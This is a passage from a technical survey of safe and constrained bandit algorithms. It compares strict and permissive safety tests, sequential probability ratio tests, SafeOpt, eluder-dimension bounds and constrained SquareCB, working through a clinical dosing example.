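The effects of the safe action's slack and the best action's gap can also be hard to separate in experiments. Pacchiano and colleagues tested OPB, the algorithm that randomises, on four actions with expected rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and expected costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The first action is the known safe one. Averaged over ten runs, regret was higher with a ceiling of 0.2 than with a ceiling of 0.8. The fourth action is the best choice under both ceilings, so all the extra regret came from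 the difficulty of establishing that it was safe. Pacchiano and colleagues attribute the extra regret to the smaller slack, which fell from 0.8 to 0.2, but the best action's gap also fell, from 0.6 to 0.

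## Tests that allow an action until it is shown to be unsafe

A strict safety test never passes a new drug that shares no features with the old one, even if the drug is safe, because no patient ever takes it. Reversing the default hypothesis removes this obstacle. The test now treats an action as safe until the data reject it, and passes the action if

$$\hat g(x,a) + e(x,a) \ge 0.$$

The test threshold is therefore $-e$ instead of $e$, so the strict test's guarantee for unsafe actions now applies to safe ones, and vice versa. On the confidence event, the true gap is at most $\hat g + e$, so a safe action passes in every round. An unsafe action can also pass, but its gap is at least $\hat g - e \ge -2e$, so the violation is at most twice the error bar.

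That limit means little at first. For the clinic's first patient, every error bar is at least 1.7, on a score that runs from 0 to 1, so every dose passes. Rejecting the high dose in patients with impaired kidneys, where its gap is −0.1, takes as much data as passing a dose with a gap of 0.1 did under the strict test. That is the equivalent of about 450 patients if the estimate is exactly right, and 1,900 at worst.

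### When the reversed default is reasonable

The reversed test suits problems where nobody knows a safe action in advance and the people affected can tolerate small violations. In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) defend it by arguing that required levels are rarely sharp. A slightly larger drop in a liver-function score has practically the same effect on a patient, and engineers build safety margins into their designs. The constraint also limits only the mean. Some patients react badly even to safe doses, and a small excess in the mean adds few such reactions.

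Both arguments depend on harm growing gradually with the size of the violation. They fail if harm rises sharply just beyond the limit, or if a single violation does permanent damage. They also offer little assurance about the early rounds, when violations can be large and only prior knowledge, such as a maximum dose taken from animal studies, limits them. A company that wants to limit how much its website annoys customers can accept these conditions. The clinic has a rule that protects every patient and a standard dose known to be safe, so it should use the strict test.

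### The sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald designed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. Suppose each trial of an action ends safely or unsafely, and the probability of a safe outcome must be at least 0.9. The test compares that rate with a clearly safe one, say 0.95:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each trial, multiply the ratio by the probability of the result at a rate of 0.9, divided by its probability at 0.95. An unsafe outcome multiplies it by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and a safe one by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947.
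3. If the ratio reaches an upper threshold, conclude that the action is unsafe. If it falls to a lower threshold, conclude that the action is safe. Otherwise run another trial.

*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) removed the lower threshold. Its learner discards an action when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ and otherwise keeps it available and continues testing it. Further plays can therefore expose an unsafe action that a lower threshold could have permanently approved because its early results happened to be good.

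With $\alpha = 0.1$, the ratio has to reach 10, so four unsafe outcomes in a row are enough to discard an action. After 100 trials, it takes 11 unsafe outcomes to discard the action, and after 1,000 trials it takes 76.

Here the required level is $\mu = 0.9$ and the separation between the two rates is $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The test has probability at most $\alpha$ of discarding a safe action with a rate of at least $\mu+\varepsilon$, however long the run. This is because any sequence of results that leads to a discard is at least $1/\alpha$ times as likely at the rate $\mu$ as at the rate $\mu+\varepsilon$. The total probability of these sequences is at most 1 at the rate $\mu$, so it is at most $\alpha$ at the rate $\mu+\varepsilon$.

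An unsafe action, by contrast, is certain to be discarded eventually, because the logarithm of its ratio rises on average with every trial. The smallest average rise for an unsafe action is

$$D = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{\mu+\varepsilon} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu-\varepsilon},$$

which is 0.0207 in the example. Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of trials of each unsafe action by $1 + \ln(1/\alpha)/D$, or about 112. With $M$ unsafe actions, the expected number of unsafe plays is at most $M$ times that, and it does not grow with the length of the run.

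The published bound is slightly too small. Its proof treats the last trial as an average one, but the trial that discards an action always has an unsafe outcome, which adds $\ln 2$ to the logarithm instead of 0.0207. Allowing for this gives

$$\frac{1}{D}\left[\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu-\varepsilon}\right],$$

or 145 trials. The bound is still finite, so the main conclusion survives. Actions that are further below the limit go much faster: at a true rate of 0.8, the same calculation gives at most 31 trials.

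### A simulation with 1,000 actions

Castellano and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 actions with a required level of 0.9 and a separation of 0.05. They drew each action's true rate uniformly between 0.8 and 1, so about half the actions were unsafe, and averaged 16 runs for each of several values of $\alpha$. The number of unsafe plays rose and then levelled off, which showed that the learner had found every unsafe action. The share of safe actions still available also levelled off. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner discarded the average unsafe action in fewer trials than the bound allows, although a few took longer. Raising $\alpha$ or $\varepsilon$ reduced the number of unsafe plays but discarded more safe actions.

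A finite number of unsafe plays can still be large. If true rates are spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9, each action is tried between 47 and 61 times on average before the test discards it. With 500 unsafe actions, that is roughly 24,000 to 31,000 unsafe plays.

The guarantee for safe actions also leaves out those with rates between 0.9 and 0.95. The longer version of the work, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, calls the test inconclusive for them. However, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average whenever more than 7.2% of outcomes are unsafe, so the test eventually discards any action with a rate below about 0.928. In this simulation, that means discarding more than a quarter of the actions that meet the required level. A smaller separation would keep more of them but lead to more unsafe plays.

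The bound on unsafe plays holds however the learner chooses among the remaining actions, so the test can be combined with any algorithm for maximizing reward. To find every unsafe action, the learner must also give each remaining action a minimum probability of being played. Otherwise, an unsafe action may remain available because the learner never tries it.

### What contexts would require

The test of Castellano and colleagues does not use contexts, so it keeps one ratio per action and assumes that the chance of a safe outcome is the same at every trial. This assumption is false for the clinic's high dose, because the expected score depends on the patient's kidneys. A single ratio for the dose would mix the two groups of patients, and the result would depend on how many from each group arrived.

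The longer version extends the method to systems that move between states, such as a robot in a room. It stores a separate mark for every pair of state and action, which works only if someone can list all the pairs and the learner can visit each one. In a clinic whose patients all differ, the method would start a new test with almost every patient.

It would need a shared model instead, such as the linear one, with error bars that hold for the whole run. The separation $\varepsilon$ carries over directly. Suppose the clinic rejects a dose for a patient when

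$$\hat g(x,a) + e(x,a) < \varepsilon.$$

On the confidence event, this rule never rejects a dose with a gap of at least $\varepsilon$, and it always rejects an unsafe dose once the error bar is below $\varepsilon/2$. Unsafe plays can therefore happen only in rounds where the error bar is at least $\varepsilon/2$. In the linear model, the number of such rounds is at most of order $d^2\log^2 T/\varepsilon^2$. This bound is no longer constant, but it grows very slowly with $T$.

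### Doubly optimistic play

Chen and colleagues use the reversed test to discard unsafe actions and an ordinary upper confidence bound algorithm to choose among the rest. Their learner keeps every action whose highest plausible gap is at least zero, then plays the one with the highest plausible reward. They call this doubly optimistic because it uses the favourable end of the error bar for both safety and reward. The strict algorithm LC-LUCB uses the unfavourable end for safety.

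A method that permits violations needs a way to count them. Chen and colleagues charge each round the larger of the reward lost and the violation:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{\, f^* - f(a_t),\; -g(a_t) \,\},$$

where $f^*$ is the expected reward of the best safe action. An action that earns more than $f^*$ must be unsafe, so the charge is never negative and a safe round cannot offset an unsafe one. In the earlier example of two treatments with a risk limit of 0.1, each patient who gets the dangerous treatment adds 0.9 to the total, whatever happens to the others.

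*Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) also adds up only the positive violations, but its learner chooses probabilities over actions, and a round counts as a violation only if the expected cost under those probabilities is too high. A safe action can therefore offset a risky one within a round, but not across rounds. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) constrains probabilities in the same way, and keeps every set of probabilities that could plausibly be safe.

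For a short list of separate actions, the number of times the doubly optimistic learner plays a bad one is at most about

$$\frac{\ln T}{2\max(\ell_a, v_a)^2},$$

where $\ell_a$ is the reward the action loses and $v_a$ is its violation, each counted as zero if negative. Smaller terms add to this. An action that exceeds the limit by 0.1 and loses no reward gets about 460 plays in 10,000 rounds, and twice as many in 100 million. The total charge also grows with $\log T$, and no choice of gaps can push it above the order of $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ for $K$ actions. Chen and colleagues prove that any algorithm with consistently low regret must play bad actions at a logarithmic rate too. For yes-or-no outcomes, their own bound is within a factor of two of that minimum.

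By accepting a fixed chance of permanently discarding a good action, Castellano and colleagues get a constant number of unsafe plays, whereas Chen and colleagues' number grows logarithmically with $T$. If the discarded action were the best one, the lost reward would grow in proportion to $T$. Doubly optimistic play avoids this by slowly widening its error bars during the run, so that a rejected action can become eligible again.

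Random draws are a poor substitute for error bars in these tests. Thompson sampling works well for reward, but Chen and colleagues found that it fails when the learner also compares a random draw of the risk with the limit. If the best safe action lies exactly on the limit, a constant share of the draws exceed the limit and the action is rejected, however much data there is. They instead compare a low percentile of the plausible risks with the limit.

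In one simulation, four actions had rewards of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 and risks of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the risk limit was 0.5. Doubly optimistic play chose the unsafe fourth action about 550 times in 50,000 rounds. Two algorithms designed for looser limits, one on total risk and one on the expected risk of a random choice, each chose it at least 8,000 times. Both stayed within their own limits, so the comparison mainly shows how much the choice of constraint matters.

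Chen and colleagues also used results from a trial of an arthritis drug at five doses from 0 to 300 mg. With a limit of 0.21 on the infection rate, the 75 mg dose was the best safe one. Unsafe plays stayed within the theoretical bound, whose main term is about 880 over 50,000 patients. The 150 mg dose had an infection rate of 0.209, so a limit of 0.20 would have made it unsafe by only 0.009. Chen and colleagues expected to need about 100,000 patients under that limit just to bring the dose below a third of all plays. They therefore prefer to measure the size of violations rather than count them, because a violation this small is almost impossible to detect and in many settings hardly matters.

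### The linear version

When the learner can choose from a continuous range of doses, it has to locate the edge of the safe range. After $t$ patients, it can estimate that edge to within about $1/\sqrt t$. A dose below the edge loses relief and a dose above it breaks the limit, so each error adds to either lost reward or total violation. Over $T$ patients, these errors add up to about $2\sqrt T$. In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep both lost reward and total violation below order $\sqrt T$ on every problem, even if all the other candidate solutions are clearly worse or clearly unsafe.

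Under a mild condition on the geometry of the limits, the DOSLB algorithm's lost reward grows only with $\log^2 T$, while its total violation grows with $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total from violations above a fixed tolerance also grows with $\log^2 T$, and DOSLB does not need to know the tolerance. With a finite list of actions, DOSLB does not have to locate the boundary of the safe region, and both lost reward and total violation grow with $\log^2 T$.

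However, DOSLB makes these small violations in almost every round. In all but about $\log^2 T$ rounds, it plays an action that earns at least as much as the best safe one. The best safe action is unique, so any other action that earns at least as much is unsafe. A clinic using DOSLB would therefore give almost every patient a dose slightly above the limit.

Chen and colleagues compared DOSLB with the strict algorithm Safe-LTS on a problem with two features, one unknown limit and a best safe reward of 2. In 30 runs of 10,000 rounds each, Safe-LTS never broke the limit but lost an average of more than 7,000 in reward, about a third of what was available. DOSLB lost essentially no reward, but its violations totaled about 800 per run on average, or 0.08 per round against a limit of 0.5. Violations larger than 0.05 had almost stopped by round 5,000. The comparison probably overstates DOSLB's advantage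 over strict methods, because another strict method, LC-LUCB, had lower regret than Safe-LTS in tests by Pacchiano and colleagues.

DOSLB is also slow. With $d$ features and $U$ unknown limits, the practical version solves $(2d)^{U+1}$ optimisation problems in each round, or 160,000 for ten features and three limits.

Chen and colleagues leave the case with contexts open, but part of the answer follows from the error bars. When the error bars contain the true values, the best safe action passes the reversed test in every context. The reward lost and the violation in each round are then at most twice their error bars, so both totals grow no faster than $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. This argument needs no known safe action, and unlike the bounds for strict enforcement, its bound does not get worse as the slack shrinks. It is still open whether lost reward can grow as slowly as $\log^2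 T$ when the contexts keep changing.

### Testing only to find the best safe action

Sometimes testing an action does no harm, for example in a simulator or a laboratory, and only the final choice has to be safe. The aim is then to find the best safe action with as few samples as possible. Gangrade and Saligrama note that most methods for this problem do not strictly enforce the safety limit while sampling.

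A learner can rule out an action by showing either that it is unsafe or that it is worse than a safe alternative. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the choice with three actions. The first is comfortably safe and has the highest reward of any safe action. The second has nearly as high a reward but is very unsafe, and the third is barely unsafe but has a much lower reward.

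Suppose the third action exceeds the safety limit by 0.01 and earns 0.5 less than the first. The reward gap is 50 times as large as the safety gap, so showing that the third action is unsafe takes about 2,500 times as many samples as showing that it earns less. For the second action, the safety test takes fewer samples. To drop an action because it earns less than the first, the learner also has to show that the first is safe, since earning less than an unsafe action is no reason to drop a candidate.

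BESIDE, the algorithm of Camilleri and colleagues, works in rounds of increasing precision. Each round first samples to estimate the gaps, spending few samples on candidates that already look clearly unsafe or clearly worse. It then samples to estimate differences in reward from actions it has found to be safe. These two tasks call for different samples. On one problem with two candidates, a learner that sampled only to compare rewards needed on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ samples for a precision of $\epsilon$, while BESIDE needed on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final choice is within $\epsilon$ of the best safe reward and exceeds no limit by more than $\epsilon$. An operator who cannot tolerate that excess has to set the limit $\epsilon$ stricter at the start.

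Camilleri and colleagues compared BESIDE with a method that first checks the safety of every action and then looks for the best safe one. With 100 separate actions, BESIDE needed about half as many samples. The researchers also adapted the idea to train classifiers under a limit on the share of positive predictions that are wrong. On income and credit data, the adapted method needed about half as many labelled examples as random sampling to meet a given limit.

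### Testing whether any safe action exists

All these methods assume that at least one action is safe. Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, test that assumption for a fixed set of actions in the linear model. In each round, their test plays the action that looks safest under the most favourable weights in the confidence set, then adds the observed margin on the tightest-looking limit to a running total. The total tends to rise if a safe action exists and fall if none does. The test stops when the total is too far from zero for noise and poor early choices to explain. The expected number of rounds is of order $d^2/g_{\max}^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $g_{\max}$ is the safest action's gap on its tightest limit. They also prove that some problems need at least the order of $d/g_{\max}^2$ rounds. Some dependence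 on $d$ is unavoidable because, if only one of $d$ separate actions is safe, the learner has to search for it. Testing whether a safe action exists is usually much faster than finding the best one, because the time depends on the gap of the safest action and not on that of an action near the edge. But the test plays unsafe actions, so it suits a laboratory or a simulator better than a clinic.

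## Tests when safety is not a linear function of the context

In the linear model, each extra unit of exposure lowers the expected safety score by the same amount. But with some drugs, side effects may stay mild up to a certain exposure and then worsen quickly. To allow for that, the clinic has to consider curves as well as straight lines, and it needs a test that works without a list of weights.

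Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of functions that the clinic considers possible for the expected score $s$. Before round $t$, it fits a function $\hat s$ to the past scores and keeps every candidate that stays close to the fit on past patients:

$$\mathcal F_t = \Big\{ s \in \mathcal F : \sum_{i<t} \big(s(x_i,a_i) - \hat s(x_i,a_i)\big)^2 \le B_t \Big\}.$$

The error budget $B_t$ must be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function stays in the set in every round. An action passes if all the remaining candidates call it safe:

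$$\min_{s \in \mathcal F_t} s(x,a) \ge b.$$

If the true function is among the candidates, every action that passes the test is safe. For a linear class, the set of candidates is the ellipse of weights, apart from the penalty term. The error bar is the gap between the fitted value and the lowest value given by any remaining candidate. A richer class has a wider error bar because it contains more functions that give similar values for past patients but different values for the next one.

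### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which the clinic updates as results arrive. The clinic first chooses a kernel $k(u,u')$, which sets how strongly the scores at two points $u$ and $u'$ are related. A point here is a combination of context and action. After $n$ results $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the score at a new point $u$ has a normal distribution with mean and variance

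$$\mu_n(u) = k_n(u)^\top (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_n^2(u) = k(u,u) - k_n(u)^\top (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_n(u).$$

The vector $k_n(u)$ contains the kernel values between $u$ and each past point, and the matrix $K_n$ contains those between each pair of past points. The mean is the estimate, and a multiple of the standard deviation $\sigma_n(u)$ replaces the error bar from the linear model.

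Suppose the clinic has given only the standard dose, to 100 patients, whose scores averaged 0.2 above the required level. It models the gap as a curve in exposure, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 0.2. Gaps at exposures a distance $r$ apart have correlation $e^{-r^2/(2\ell^2)}$, where the length scale $\ell$ is 1. With a multiplier of 2, the test gives:

| | Standard dose | High dose, healthy kidneys | High dose, impaired kidneys |
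|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Estimated gap | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.149 |
| Standard deviation | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.133 |
| Estimated gap minus error bar | 0.147 | 0.081 | −0.116 |
| Result | pass | pass | reject |

The standard deviation grows with distance from the data, so a small increase in exposure passes the test and a large one fails. The kernel determines how far from the data the standard deviation stays small. With a length scale of 0.5, the high dose would also fail for the patient with healthy kidneys, by 0.019.

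The multiplier of 2 is only a rule of thumb. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) use a multiplier whose square is

$$2N + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta).$$

Here $N$ bounds the squared norm of the true function, which measures its size and roughness under the kernel, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ results could provide about the function. With this multiplier, the intervals hold in every round, even if the true function is not a random draw from the Gaussian process. But for 100 patients and $\delta = 0.02$, the multiplier would be more than 600, and the clinic could not certify any dose from its data. Later work has tightened such bounds, though the worst-case result of Hu and Simchi-Levi limits how much they can be tightened for some kernels.

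### SafeOpt: extending the safe set through smoothness

Sui and colleagues' algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the best action on a finite list while trying only safe ones. It has no contexts, and its safety limit is a floor $h$ on the reward itself. It starts from a set of actions known to be safe and assumes that the reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between actions. In each round, SafeOpt:

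1. updates the interval for each action, keeping only the part that also lies in all its earlier intervals;
2. adds an action to the safe set if some action already in the set has a lower bound of at least $h$ plus $L$ times the distance between the two;
3. picks out the safe actions that might be the best one, and those that might certify a new neighbour if their reward turns out to be high;
4. plays whichever of these has the widest interval.

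In the clinic's example, the lower bound on the standard dose's gap is 0.147. If the clinic knows that the score falls by at most 0.4 per unit of exposure, the second step certifies exposures up to 0.62. If it knows only that the score falls by at most 1 per unit, the step certifies exposures up to 0.40, which excludes the high dose even for patients with healthy kidneys. Results at the newly certified exposures may then extend the certified set again.

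This expansion has a limit, however many rounds the clinic runs. If the clinic can learn each score only to within 0.05, the expansion stops at an exposure of 0.625, where the true gap is 0.05. It also cannot cross an unsafe range to reach a safe one on the other side. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best action a safe learner could reach with estimates of that accuracy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt plays only safe actions and, after a finite number of rounds, identifies one within $\epsilon$ of that best reachable action.

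The fourth step makes SafeOpt explore the edge of the safe set even where rewards are low. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that plays the certified action with the highest plausible reward. They ran both methods for 100 rounds on 100 random functions, with 100 starting points for each function. SafeOpt had lower regret on average, because the simpler rule sometimes skipped a low-reward action at the edge that would have let it certify better ones. On real film ratings, with the average rating as the floor, both methods made unsafe recommendations very rarely, and an ordinary bandit algorithm made them much sooner. The results were similar on data from rats with spinal cord injuries, where the actions were patterns of electrical stimulation.

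The operator must also supply the Lipschitz constant, and if it is too low, the test can certify unsafe actions. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises earlier methods for adding this critical setting and relies on the Gaussian process alone. Sui and colleagues note that, in practice, SafeOpt can also drop the Lipschitz step and certify an action when its own lower bound is above the floor, as in the general recipe.

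SafeOpt is designed to find a good action, not to earn reward during the search. To bound regret, Amani and colleagues extended Safe-LUCB, including its initial phase of random safe actions, to Gaussian processes in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020).

### The eluder dimension: how long uncertainty can last

General classes of functions, such as decision trees or neural networks, usually have no formula for the error bar. A proof that bounds regret still has to show that the error bars eventually narrow, but for some classes they can stay wide for a very long time.

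Suppose patients fall into $M$ types, and a new drug is harmless to all but possibly one, which the clinic cannot identify in advance. There are only $M+1$ candidate functions: one for each possible exception, and one with no exception. But a harmless result for one type rules out only that type as the exception, so every untested type remains in doubt.

The eluder dimension measures this problem. A new point is $\epsilon$-independent of earlier points if two candidates differ by more than $\epsilon$ at the new point even though their squared differences at the earlier points add up to at most $\epsilon^2$. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some single threshold $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$, each point is $\epsilon'$-independent of all those before it. For the drug with one possible exception, the dimension is $M$. For linear functions of $d$ features, it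 is at most of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

In *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2026) prove that the drug example is hard for every safe learner. The drug earns a reward of 1 and no treatment earns 0. The drug has a cost of 1 for the exceptional type and 0 for the others, and the ceiling on expected cost is 1/2. Suppose a learner would obey the ceiling with probability at least $1-\delta$ whichever candidate were true. If the drug is harmless to everyone, this learner still loses at least $\min(T,M)/8$ in reward with probability at least $1-4\delta$. With 1,000 types and 1,000 patients, that is at least 125. The learner can usually give the drug to an untested type with probability at most 1/2, because that type may be the exception. A strict test of individual actions does even worse because it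 never allows the drug for anyone.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, turned the general recipe into an algorithm with a regret bound. It uses an online regression oracle, a method that predicts each safety signal before seeing it and whose squared errors add up to at most a known amount $Q$. In each round the algorithm:

1. keeps the candidates that are close enough to the oracle's past predictions;
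2. forms an optimistic set of actions that at least one candidate calls safe, and a pessimistic set that all candidates call safe;
3. asks a standard learning algorithm, which knows nothing about safety, to choose from the optimistic set;
4. converts that choice into one from the pessimistic set and plays it.

With probability at least $1-3\delta$, every action is safe and the regret is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^T V_t(\kappa) + \kappa \inf_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha T + \frac{20\,Q\,\mathcal E(\alpha)}{\alpha}\right\} + \text{regret of the standard algorithm},$$

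for whichever $\kappa > 0$ makes the bound smallest. $\mathcal E(\alpha)$ is the eluder dimension at threshold $\alpha$. If it hardly changes with $\alpha$, the expression in braces is of order $\sqrt{TQ\mathcal E}$ at its smallest. The term $V_t(\kappa)$ is the loss from the conversion in the fourth step, minus credit for what the safe action teaches the learner about the constraint. It stays large when the safe actions are poor and also uninformative, as with a new drug that shares no features with the old one. Sridharan and Yoo prove that if the average of $V_t(\kappa)$ stays large, no safe algorithm can bring its average regret to zero.

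For linear constraints, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for the best earlier result in their setting. This setting is easier than the clinic's in one respect, because the learner sees after each round what every action's loss would have been, and only safety feedback is limited to the chosen action. Regret is also measured against a weaker benchmark, the best single action that is safe in every context of the run.

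Pacchiano and colleagues cover the bandit case, where the learner sees the reward and cost of only the chosen action. Their algorithm OPNLB works with finite classes of functions and limits the expected cost of a random choice. As Hu and colleagues restate it, the regret bound is

$$C\left[\sqrt{T d_r \gamma_r} + d_r + \frac{1-r_0}{\Gamma}\left(\sqrt{T d_c \gamma_c} + d_c\right)\right],$$

where $d_r$ and $d_c$ are the eluder dimensions of the reward and cost classes, $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$ grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The ratio $(1-r_0)/\Gamma$ is the same price of safety as in the linear case, but here it multiplies only the cost part.

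### Replacing the eluder dimension with offline regression

Hu and colleagues wanted a bound that depends on the size of a class and not on its eluder dimension. They measure size by covering numbers: how many functions it takes for every function in the class to lie within a small distance $u$ of one of them. Since the drug example has few candidates and is still hard, they need an extra condition. Their method, CS-UCCB, assumes that:

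- contexts are independent draws from one fixed distribution;
- there is a known safe action with the same known expected cost, below the ceiling $\tau$, in every context;
- the reward and cost classes contain the true functions, and the logarithms of their covering numbers grow only like a power of $\log(1/u)$;
- the cost class is convex, meaning that the average of any two candidate cost functions is also a candidate;
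- the learner has an offline regression method for each class, with a known error budget that holds even though the learner chose its own data.

Offline regression fits one function to all past data at once, as ordinary least squares does. The error budget limits the total squared difference between that function and the true one over those data. An online oracle has to predict each result before receiving it, which is harder.

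In each round, CS-UCCB fits a reward function and a cost function, and keeps as candidates all cost functions within the error budget of the cost fit. It then allows only probability distributions over actions whose expected cost is at most $\tau$ under every candidate. Among these, it picks the one that maximises the fitted reward plus two bonuses. The first bonus favours actions that earlier policies were unlikely to choose in this context. The second is $1/\Gamma$ times the disagreement about cost among the candidates, and it compensates for caution in the same way as the larger bonus in LC-LUCB.

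To calculate the first bonus, the learner must compute how likely its earlier policies would have been to choose each action for the current patient. CS-UCCB stores every past policy and replays them all in order for each new context. This takes $t$ optimisations in round $t$, which adds up to about 50 million over 10,000 rounds.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the method keeps the expected cost within the ceiling in every round, and would have done so in any other context. For a fixed number of actions and a fixed slack, the regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and the part due to cost uncertainty grows with $1/\Gamma$. The method needs no initial exploration phase, because from the first round it can mix an uncertain action with the safe one. Hu and colleagues extend the result to continuous ranges of actions under a further condition on the reward class.

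As with OPB, the guarantee limits only the expected cost averaged over the random choice of action, which is too weak for the clinic's rule. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the ceiling is 1/4 and a risky action has an expected cost between 7/16 and 9/16 in every context. A strict test would always reject this action, but CS-UCCB may play it with probability 4/9 from the first round, because $4/9 \times 9/16 = 1/4$, which does not exceed the ceiling.

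The error budgets are also large. In the same example, candidate costs differ by at most 1/8, so their squared differences add up to at most $n/64$ after $n$ rounds. With $\delta = 0.02$, the budget is about 567 at round 36,000, while $n/64$ is about 563. The data therefore cannot rule out any candidate cost function in the first 36,000 rounds, and the limit on the risky action's probability stays the same.

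The proof relies on convexity. A convex class with small covering numbers must lie close to a linear space of low dimension, so the argument that makes linear error bars shrink also applies to it. The algorithm doesn't need to construct that space. Hu and colleagues also show that their assumptions force the eluder dimension of the cost class to be small, so their condition on costs is at least as strong as the one it replaces. The gain is in rewards, whose class need not be convex. For a family of problems that they constructed, the reward part of the OPNLB bound grows like $T^{5/8}\sqrt{\log T}$, and theirs grows like $\sqrt T(\log T)^{3/2}$. Ignoring constants, theirs is smaller only in runs of more than about 200 billion rounds. Both are upper bounds on regret, so the comparison doesn't show which algorithm does better in practice.

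### Constrained SquareCB: a limit on total violation

All these tests need a set of plausible functions, and finding the worst one for each action can be slow or impossible when the function class is large. Many regression methods return only predictions, not such a set. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) drops the per-action test and uses the predictions directly.

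Their algorithm gives each action a score equal to its estimated loss plus a weight $\mu$ times its estimated cost, where lower is better. If $\hat y_a$ is the score of action $a$ and $\hat y_{\min}$ is the lowest score among the $K$ actions, each action other than the leader gets probability

$$p_a = \frac{1}{K + \gamma(\hat y_a - \hat y_{\min})},$$

and the leader gets the rest. The constant $\gamma$ controls how much the algorithm explores. In each round, the algorithm finds the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost of the random choice down to the budget. The weight is zero if the estimate is already within the budget, and it cannot exceed $2/\Gamma$. Earlier methods of this kind raise or lower the weight according to past violations, so cheap rounds can pay for expensive ones later.

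The per-context theorem holds for any sequence of contexts, even one chosen by an adversary. It assumes that every context has some choice with expected cost at least $\Gamma$ below the budget, and that the operator knows $\Gamma$. With high probability, regret is then of order $\sqrt{KTQ}/\Gamma$, where $Q$ is the total squared error of the regression method. The total violation, summed over only the rounds in which expected cost exceeds the budget, is at most of order $\sqrt{KTQ}$. The average violation therefore tends to zero, but the theorem does not guarantee that any particular action or round is safe. The algorithm compares an estimate with the budget without subtracting an error bar, like a safety test with a threshold of zero.

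Violations can be large in the early rounds. Suppose the clinic defines cost as 1 minus the safety score, chooses between two doses, has a slack of 0.2, and uses regression methods with a total squared error of at most 5. With probability 94%, the theorem limits the average violation to 0.41 over 10,000 patients and 0.04 over a million. The limit for 10,000 patients is weak, since the largest possible violation is 0.5.

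Pandit and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated control problems in which small violations are tolerable. In the first, it chose among six controllers for a drone, with a budget on how far the drone overshot its target height. In the second, it chose among eight thermostat schedules for a building, with a budget on discomfort. Total violation was six to nine times lower than with two earlier methods, and regret was lower or similar. Both budgets applied to the average over contexts, so the experiments did not test the per-context theorem.

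### Abstaining in unfamiliar contexts

If the clinic cannot justify assuming a class of functions, it may still believe that similar patients respond similarly. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study what a learner can do with little more than this assumption. In each round, the learner either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a fixed policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy's expected reward is positive in the most familiar context and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between contexts. A context's distance from the most familiar one measures how unfamiliar it is.

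The first of Liaw and Plaut's two impossibility results concerns distributions with such heavy tails that the average distance is infinite. For any such distribution, there is a reward function under which every learner that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. One example is $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$, whose expected value in the first round is minus infinity. Waiting a fixed number of rounds or committing with a fixed probability doesn't help, so the learner has to consider how unfamiliar the context is before it commits.

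The second result shows that caution can also lead to high regret. Suppose every context lies at distance $T$ from the familiar one, and as far as the learner knows, the reward for committing could be either 1 everywhere or $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$. With $L = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, committing even once adds 999 to the regret if the second reward function is the true one, while never committing gives a regret of 1,000 if the first is. No algorithm can therefore guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$.

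A safety test therefore cannot use smoothness alone to certify an action far from past data. If the standard dose has a gap of 0.2 and the score can fall by 0.4 per unit of exposure, results at that dose can certify at most another 0.5 units of exposure. More patients on the standard dose would not extend that range. The clinic's scores are bounded, so a single bad dose could not cause unlimited loss, but its rule forbids even one. The clinic must reject the new dose for patients outside the range and accept the lost relief, unless it can collect safe results closer to them or justify a stronger model.

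Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm is less strict than that. It always abstains at distances greater than about $\ln T$. Closer in, it divides the contexts into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results show that committing there is harmful. It therefore treats distant contexts as unsafe by default and nearby ones as safe by default, and it accepts some harm in the nearby ones. With $n$ features, its expected regret is of order

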